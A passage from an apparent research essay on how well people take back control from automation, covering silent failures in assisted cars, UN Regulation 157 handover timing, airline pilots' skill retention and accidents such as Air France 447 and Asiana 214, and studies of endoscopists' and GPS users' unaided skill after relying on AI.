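All the time budgets above assume that the car detects that the driver needs to take over. In a silent failure, the car doesn't detect a hazard, or plans a path into one, and continues without warning the driver. This is a particular danger in cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed but rely on the driver to watch the road constantly.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each faced six silent failures on a city route. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night. In three failures, the hazard was in view from the start, and in the other three something hid it at first, such as a parked car in front of a pedestrian. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

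Drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of cases. On average, they acted with 1.1 seconds to spare. The margin was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than during the day, and about a second shorter when the hazard was hidden at first.

The true failure rate could well be higher. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, and the researchers counted this as a success without testing whether the car would have avoided the collision. With so little time left, some of these successes would probably have been crashes. The participants had also practised on a silent failure and then met six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to be suspicious of the car.

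Wang and colleagues also tried projecting information onto the driver's view of the road. Drawing boxes around the objects the car had detected improved drivers' awareness, since a pedestrian without a box was a clue that the car had missed them. Showing the car's planned path increased drivers' trust in the car, even though it was about to fail. Neither display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, though the researchers found signs that better awareness helped. Designers who choose the display that makes drivers trust the car more might therefore choose the wrong one.

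### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to use this evidence to set speed limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver having to watch. It originally limited this automated driving to 60 km/h, but the amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h.

When the car requests a handover, it must give a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and make the warning stronger within four seconds. It must also switch off any film or game on its built-in screens, but this doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to do so.

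Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and slightly more than 8.65 seconds, the sum of Liang and colleagues' averages. It is too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment and for some drivers in the British experiment. It may also be too short for many drivers to get a full picture of the traffic.

However, the car must keep driving itself during these ten seconds and, if the driver does not respond, until it has stopped. The driver can still take over while it is stopping. Suppose the car holds a speed of 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for this manoeuvre. It takes another nine seconds to stop, so if the driver never responds, the car is stationary after 19 seconds and about 520 metres. For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the car must make the request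 early enough to stop before reaching it.

The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is available to take over. It must look for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and warn the driver if it hasn't found at least two in the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. Someone who falls asleep might therefore have their eyes closed for 45 seconds before the request, and for at least ten more before the car begins to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car can drive itself in the meantime.

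The protection is weaker in two situations. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit, the car may begin to stop immediately and may be unable to meet all the usual requirements. The protection is also weaker when the car fails to detect a hazard, because it will not ask the driver to take over, even though the regulation requires manufacturers to build cars that recognise every situation in which they need to hand over.

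### Leaving the fallback to the machine

Better alerts can't solve the problem of the slowest drivers. To give every driver 25.7 seconds of warning at 130 km/h, a car would have to detect trouble about 930 metres ahead. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that see further and cars that warn each other. These would help with roadworks but not with a burst tyre. Even when a much earlier warning is possible, Liang and colleagues report that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

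If people can't take over in time, the machine has to provide the fallback, as Bainbridge argued for fast failures in industrial plants. For a car, this usually means stopping safely, and Regulation 157 already requires this when a driver doesn't respond. In most cases, the car then needs its driver only to continue the journey, not to prevent a crash. This allocation is sensible because only the machine's part has to happen within seconds.

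Another possibility is to have no driver. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their safety claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

Waymo's robotaxis in the United States already operate with nobody at the wheel ready to take over. Remote staff can give a car guidance in ambiguous situations, but the car does the driving. A remote worker who takes 20 seconds to understand a blocked street may delay the passengers, but the delay needn't endanger them if the car can wait safely.

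Waymo publishes comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If these comparisons are fair, removing the human fallback doesn't have to make driving more dangerous.

This arrangement is harder to use on freeways, where a car that stops in its lane to wait for guidance may be hit from behind at high speed. Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before it offered them driverless rides on freeways.

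Remote staff are of limited use if a car enters a closed road without detecting a problem. A driverless car is as vulnerable to such silent failures as one with a driver, and it has nobody on board who might notice them. Waymo could withdraw the service, which was tolerable because passengers could take slower streets or find a human driver, so the backup came from outside the company. Such a pause would be much more disruptive in a city where few people still drove for a living.

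### From seconds of warning to office work

The times measured in these experiments are almost useless for estimating how long an office worker needs to take over from an AI agent. Ben Morrison, one of the Macquarie researchers, points out that even pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take control, while drivers have seconds. An accountant may have hours or days to do the same.

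The difference between responding and being ready probably also applies to work other than driving. Suppose that an AI agent preparing a company's payroll stops working at noon, and the payments are due at 5 p.m. A clerk opens the file within a minute, but needs two hours to work out which records the agent has already changed and four more to finish the job, so the payments are an hour late. An employer who tests only how fast staff answer an alert would miss this problem.

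The employer has much the same choice as the car designer. The agent could raise the alarm by 11 a.m., or it could have a safe fallback, such as paying everyone last month's salary and making corrections later. Some office work has no such fallback, because stopping halfway is worse than either finishing or never starting. Silent failures could also be harder to deal with in an office, because a driver who misses one finds out within seconds, whereas a wrong tax code may go unnoticed for months while the agent repeats the mistake.

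The driving experiments are least informative about lost skill, because their participants already knew how to drive and the car usually drove itself for only a few minutes before they had to take over. A clerk who has left payroll to an agent for three years may need much longer than six hours, or may no longer be able to do it at all.

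## Airline pilots: skill tests and accident reports

Airline pilots learned to fly by hand and have since spent thousands of hours watching a machine do it, much like the clerk who left payroll to an agent for three years. Researchers can test pilots in realistic simulators to measure how much skill they have kept. When a pilot takes over from the automation and the plane crashes, investigators can often use the aircraft's recorders to reconstruct events second by second.

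### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Before airliners were highly automated, psychologists already knew that some flying skills fade faster than others. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people in an aircraft simulator and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still control the aircraft nearly as well as before, but had forgotten much more of the procedures. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the skills that faded as mental ones, such as remembering the next step, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is wrong.

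The people in the 1971 experiment had stopped flying altogether, but pilots of automated airliners still fly regularly. They can sometimes switch the autopilot off, and they are supposed to check what it does. Casner and colleagues tested whether this maintains their skills. They put 16 pilots from US airlines, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Each flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. A copilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

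The researchers first varied who controlled the aircraft, while a computer supplied the route. With the most automation, the autopilot flew. With less, pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, which calculates and shows which way to steer. With the least, they had only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when the pilot was off by more than 10 knots in speed or 300 feet in altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

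On the arrival, pilots made errors in 5 of 144 assignments under autopilot, 16 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 13 when flying by hand without it. The error rate by hand was about 10%, roughly three times the rate under autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pilots made very few errors on the approach. They had the most trouble controlling speed on the missed approach, with errors in 12 of 32 assignments in one manual condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which condition was worse.

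Next, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and automatically switches to each new leg of the route. Pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. All but one could still tune the equipment, and all but one reached the beacon. But seven were then wrong by two nautical miles or more about where to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, four failed to set the final course and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

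Finally, the researchers secretly made some instruments give false readings and disabled the system that would normally announce the failure.

| What failed | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | What happened next | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Pilot's heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
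| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

The pilots were good at noticing a problem but much worse at identifying it before it caused trouble. Other altimeters in the cockpit were still correct, and all five pilots who didn't check them strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, the pilots had no correct reading to compare them with, and 15 came close to a stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. At the first stall warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

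Casner and colleagues attribute the contrast to how pilots learned each skill and whether they still use it. Pilots once practised moving the controls and scanning the instruments until they no longer had to think about it, and such habits last. Eleven of the 16 pilots also still flew without the autopilot at least sometimes. Knowing where the aircraft is and what comes next can't become a habit in the same way, because both change throughout the flight. The computer now keeps track of them, so pilots get practice only if they follow along in their heads.

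To find out whether they did, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what kind of thing they were thinking about. Their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20% of the time under autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56. The researchers suspect that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight and lost skill as a result. But easily distracted people may make more errors whether or not they have lost any skill. The estimate is also very imprecise. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .8.

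The pilots had also not taken the same test years earlier, so they may never have been very good at these mental skills. The contrast between control and navigation is less sharp than the paper's summary suggests. Pilots made errors in about 8% of the assignments that tested manual control and 17% of those that tested navigation, and the two sets of tasks may not have been equally hard. The navigation errors were much larger, though. Pilots who missed an altitude while navigating by beacon missed it by 4,686 feet on average, compared with less than 1,000 feet when they were only controlling the aircraft.

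This suggests that an employer should test whether staff can diagnose a problem as well as whether they can still carry out the steps. For example, it could ask software engineers to find an unknown fault in a program without AI. Asking them to write a routine function by hand would mostly test skills that last without practice.

### Recent practice and precise flying

Other researchers measured manual control in finer detail and found that it depends on recent practice. Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline for a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, which led to a journal article in 2010. The pilots flew an approach in cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic control of engine power, and then had to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22% of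 them tolerable but weak, although all had just passed their yearly licence check.

In the previous month, the pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand. Those who had flown more of these held a steadier speed on the approach, with a correlation of −.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed. They also moved the controls less. Total flying hours made no difference. But recent practice didn't predict how closely pilots kept to the approach path. Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures of performance, and 12 of the links were statistically significant at the 5% level. About four would be by chance, so some of the weaker ones are probably not real.

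In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen pilots from one European airline on a manual approach in a simulator. The short-haul pilots, who had each made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, kept closer to the path than the long-haul pilots, who had made about three. Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul predicted their precision better than their total flying hours or the time since flight school did.

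In an earlier study of 57 pilots, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), long-haul captains strayed on average more than twice as far from the path as short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the limits for keeping a licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the number of failures about 7% of the time, but it is not a plausible explanation for the difference in average deviation.

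Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots keep their manual control fairly well and found no link between this skill and recent practice, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that manual control erodes. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured skill. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, so a pilot who drifted within the limits got a perfect score. They also had few well-practised pilots to compare with the rest, because only two of the 16 ever flew without the flight director to keep up their skills. Both results make sense if hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but seldom becomes dangerous.

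That may be too reassuring, given that a quarter of the long-haul captains exceeded the licence limits. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying was below the standard for their licence. Those pilots had overrated their skills, much like the drivers in the Macquarie experiment who overrated their awareness. Even when average performance is acceptable, a minority of pilots may struggle in an emergency.

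None of these researchers randomly assigned pilots to get more or less practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann chose their participants at random, which avoids testing only confident volunteers but doesn't make the groups alike. At each rank, their long-haul pilots were older than the short-haul pilots, and they flew the Airbus A340, which is much heavier than the short-haul pilots' A320. In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge that the effect of practice may be mixed up with the effect of the aircraft. Ebbatson's pilots had some choice about how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may choose to do it more often.

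The difference between the two fleets is also hard to attribute to automation, because both were highly automated and had similar cockpits. Long-haul pilots would land less often even without an autopilot, because their flights are longer. The comparison is therefore evidence that people lose precision without practice, but only indirect evidence that automation causes the loss.

A better experiment would randomly assign pilots to fly either every suitable approach by hand for a year or none, and test them all before and after. The nearest evidence comes from students learning a much simpler skill. In a review of research on skill retention, MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised keeping a moving marker on target. They trained for one hour or eight, then stopped for between a day and two years. The longer the gap, the worse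 they performed, and after two years those who had trained for eight hours were no better than those who had trained for one. The experiment shows that manual skills can fade, but eight hours of training is very little compared with a pilot's career.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

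| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The less experienced copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speed readings. The pilot flying moves the stick from side to side, nearly as far as it will go. |
| 0:31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
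| 0:44 | The pilot has steadied the wings and lowered the nose to about 6 degrees above the horizon. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot selects full power and raises the nose again. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12 | The pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
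| 4:23 | The recording ends. |

The crew noticed almost immediately that the speed readings had failed, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Although the second copilot saw that it was climbing and asked several times for a descent, the crew never recognised the stall. The BEA notes that crews at this stage of a flight generally trust the automation and think mainly about navigation and fuel. These pilots had discussed the turbulence ahead but not the possibility of losing their speed readings.

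They also handled the aircraft badly. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the BEA's account of the causes includes inappropriate control inputs that destabilised the flight path. The pilot flying had made only one landing in the previous 30 days, but this is weak evidence of deskilling because landings give no practice in hand-flying at 35,000 feet or recovering from a stall there. All three pilots had practised dealing with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season. However, the only stall exercises the BEA lists for the two copilots came from their A320 training, which they completed in 1998 and 2004, so they may never have properly learned to recover from a stall at high altitude.

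The stall warning's design then made things worse. The warning stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall, because the measured speed was so low that the system treated it as invalid, and resumed when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. Flying magazine reports that the BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low speeds. But the warning had sounded for 54 seconds before it stopped, so this flaw can't explain how the aircraft stalled.

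When Casner and colleagues made all the speed readings fail, 15 of their 16 experienced pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning. The crew of Air France 447 also set it off, but they faced the same difficulty without notice, at night and in turbulence, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were simply incompetent.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway had been out of service for five weeks, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*, so the crew had to judge their own descent. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With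 Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The crew approached too high. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft started to climb because someone had set a higher target altitude. About 82 seconds before impact, at 1,600 feet, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine power back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this put the autothrottle, which controls engine power, into a mode that no longer maintained the speed.

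About 35 seconds before impact, at 500 feet, the speed had fallen to the correct 137 knots. But the engines were still at idle, so the speed kept falling, and the aircraft was descending too fast. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. One of them called for a go-around (a missed approach) 1.5 seconds before impact. The aircraft hit the seawall at 106 knots.

Lost awareness explains most of this accident. For more than a minute, the pilots relied on a machine to hold their speed after it had stopped doing so. This resembled a silent failure in a car, except that the equipment had not broken and the pilot had accidentally switched the function off. If anyone had noticed the falling speed at 500 feet, they would only have needed to add power and climb away.

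Skill mattered earlier, when the crew mismanaged a descent in clear weather without the usual guidance. The pilot flying was still training on the 777, so inexperience with the aircraft was probably part of the problem. The NTSB also found that Asiana emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, which would have given its pilots little chance to keep up the skill.

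The design was also confusing. The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems as a contributing factor, along with the inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had ["over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted"]. More hand-flying might have made the pilots check their speed by habit, but a clear alert that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed would have addressed the problem more directly.

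### The takeovers that investigators do not see

These accidents show how taking over can go wrong, but not how often it does. Investigators start with crashes and serious incidents, so they may never examine cases where the autopilot disconnected and the pilot flew on without trouble, or where the autopilot prevented an accident. Accident reports therefore cover some of the failures but not the total number of takeovers, which we would need to calculate a failure rate.

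BEA's *Interim Report n°2* (2009) on the Air France 447 crash examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable speed readings at cruising altitude. The crews kept control and, apart from some deliberate descents, stayed within about 1,000 feet of that altitude. This shows that ordinary crews could survive the same failure. But we can't conclude that one in 14 such failures ends in a crash, because the report covered only cases with enough recorded information to study, and there may have been many others that nobody reported.

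Ebbatson describes another successful takeover, in 2008, when a fault in an A330's flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying. One success or one crash can't establish how often pilots succeed, but this case shows that pilots of a highly automated aircraft can keep the necessary skill.

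Data from ordinary flights are more useful because they include the takeovers that went well. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports an analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots moved the rudder back and forth excessively after the autopilot disconnected during an approach. This suggests that clumsy takeovers are common at that airline, although they usually still end in a normal landing. The article also says that pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear the airline's monitoring system will flag their mistakes. If so, the monitoring could reveal a loss of skill but may also contribute to it by discouraging practice.

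It is even harder to count the accidents that automation has prevented. Hart said after the Asiana investigation that "Automation has made aviation safer", and newer, more automated airliners have fewer fatal accidents per flight than earlier generations. They also have better engines, better warning systems and better-trained crews, so automation can't explain all of the improvement. The Boeing 747 experiment provides more direct but much more limited evidence. During the arrival, the same pilots made about a third as many errors with the autopilot as without it. An airline that made its pilots fly everything by hand to preserve their skill would have to expect more such errors on every flight, although the errors in the experiment were not accidents.

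## Unaided skill observed over time: endoscopists and users of satellite navigation

Most researchers who tested airline pilots tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't tell how much skill any pilot had lost. Measuring the same people before and after they start using a machine gives better evidence. This is fairly easy with endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, because their clinics already record what they find.

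During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist searches the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of cancer, but the rate doesn't measure how many adenomas the endoscopist missed, because nobody knows how many were there. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

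### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

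Before AI arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of the 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Because the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, the researchers also calculated an odds ratio adjusted for sex, age group, alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and differences between endoscopists. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of patients in whom the doctor finds one divided by the number in whom they don't, which was 226/569, or 0.40, before AI. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the odds were 31% lower after AI for otherwise similar patients. Applied to the original rate of 28.4%, this gives a rate of about 21.5%, so the differences adjusted for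 don't explain the fall.

After AI was introduced, the endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, up from six. This suggests that the growths they missed were mainly the less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a decline in detecting those too.

The fall also varied greatly between the centres.

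| Centre | Detection rate without AI, before | Detection rate without AI, after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the better centres had more room to decline, or that the pattern is regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without AI. Regression to the mean could explain why Centre 3 fell further than Centre 2, but it can't easily explain why all four fell.

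### Other explanations for the fall

The patients may have changed. Those who came after AI arrived were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The adjustment for age was crude, because it only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou considers differences between the patients a major concern and thinks the adjustment probably did not remove all of them.

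The results with AI make this concern more serious. On days when the AI was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. If AI adds anything like the eight percentage points seen in the randomised trials, the rate should have gone up. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as healthier patients, had lowered the rate on all days. The second explanation seems at least as likely, but the difference between the two rates could also be due to chance.

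Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had also used AI and become worse at working without it, which would have made the benefit of AI look larger than it was. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI.

Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the increase could have affected the results. But they counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the number rose mainly because the centres had stopped screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.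 Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel would help settle this, but the researchers had none.

A third possibility is that doctors saved the patients most likely to have adenomas for days with AI. That would have lowered the rate without AI even if the doctors were as skilled as ever, but it is unlikely because the date determined whether the AI was on. Zhou points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned. But even perfect random assignment would only make them comparable with the patients who had AI in the same months, and the study compares them with patients from the previous autumn.

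Finally, the doctors may have found less because they were trying less hard. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping.

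Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend less effort looking for them and more on other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They argue that this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study doesn't show that the doctors got better at anything else, though it measured little that would reveal this.

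Whether a doctor missed an adenoma through lack of skill or lack of effort matters a great deal for taking back control, though not for the patient, because people can in principle start trying harder the same day. But the Polish doctors could see that the AI was off, and if their performance really fell, seeing this was not enough to restore it.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine. That description is fair. The study makes it more likely that AI can weaken unaided performance within months, but too many other things changed at the same time for the six percentage points to be a good estimate of the effect.

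### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Researchers in two other countries have looked for the same effect in endoscopists and not found it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

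| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to the Polish doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This result makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but the data are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points.

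The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some may have paid little attention to it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by using a machine they don't rely on. The less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, so their results would be more informative, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after it was removed. They were also still learning over a period of about two years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. If AI mainly makes doctors overlook very small polyps, a study that counts only polyps of 5 mm or more would not detect this.

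Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill might therefore disappear once people work without AI for a while.

Results from Japan don't fit this explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Much like the doctors in Poland, those at this hospital worked both with and without AI, but they did so for three years. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived maintained a high rate without it, and the other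 doctors' rate didn't change significantly.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by pointing out trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers were about two centimetres across on average, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways they had not measured. This is plausible, but it also makes their main result less certain. If the patients examined without AI had more disease, doctors would have found more in them even if their skill had not changed. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for other reasons, and the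 researchers acknowledge that readers should treat their results with caution.

Together, the three studies make a large, general loss of detection skill seem less likely than the Polish results alone suggested. They don't rule out a smaller loss, or one that affects only doctors who rely heavily on AI.

### A year with cancer specialists

Detection rates can show that performance changed, but not how people's daily work changed. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff for a year at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they asked staff to think aloud while working.

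By the hospital's own measures, the AI made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and some staff began to put less work into each plan. One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the pattern of radiation, used to make three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough.

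By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop, they managed it but took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal, and Ehsan and colleagues report no planning times from before the AI arrived. The rest of the evidence for lost skill is self-reported, and the study's workshops encouraged staff to discuss such losses. People can overrate their own abilities, as the pilots and drivers did, but they could just as easily exaggerate a loss that worries them. The researchers also changed the system during the year, adding a display of who had altered each plan and why, partly to make staff less reliant on the AI.

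We can't learn from the study how much skill the staff lost, but it helps us understand how a loss might begin. The staff cut back on effort first and only later reported losing speed. The hospital's measures would not have revealed either change, because they only recorded how well people worked with the AI. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. If effort typically falls before speed does, three months may have been long enough for the doctors in Poland to become less thorough but too short for them to forget much.

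Some people kept practising their skills. One participant made at least one plan a week without AI. In another team, staff tried to predict the AI's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. Some senior doctors ignored the AI in unusual cases. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in those cases, and it is unclear how they would learn when not to.

### Walking with directions

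People have used satellite navigation, or GPS, for much longer than doctors have used AI, so studying its users could show how unaided skill changes over years instead of months. GPS also takes over a skill that many people once practised daily. A driver with GPS doesn't have to remember landmarks or keep track of where they are, much as the airline pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator normally left tracking their position to the flight computer.

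Ishikawa, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008), in *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system*, had people walk six routes. According to *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), one group followed GPS, another used maps, and a third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had shown it to them once. At the end of each route, participants pointed towards the start and drew the way they had come. The GPS group did worse than the unaided group, though the comparison is a little unfair because the unaided group had already seen each route.

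The experiment measured what people learned about particular streets, so it tells us about situation awareness more than about skill.

*Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* (Javadi et al., 2017) measured brain activity while people navigated through film of a real environment. The hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, was more active when participants chose the way themselves than when they received instructions at each turn. Its activity increased with the difficulty of the navigation only when they chose for themselves. The study doesn't show that following directions causes the region or the skill to deteriorate afterwards.

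### Thirteen drivers, three years later

To look for a lasting effect, Dahmani and Bohbot estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, had used GPS in their lives. They then tested the drivers' navigation in virtual mazes without GPS.

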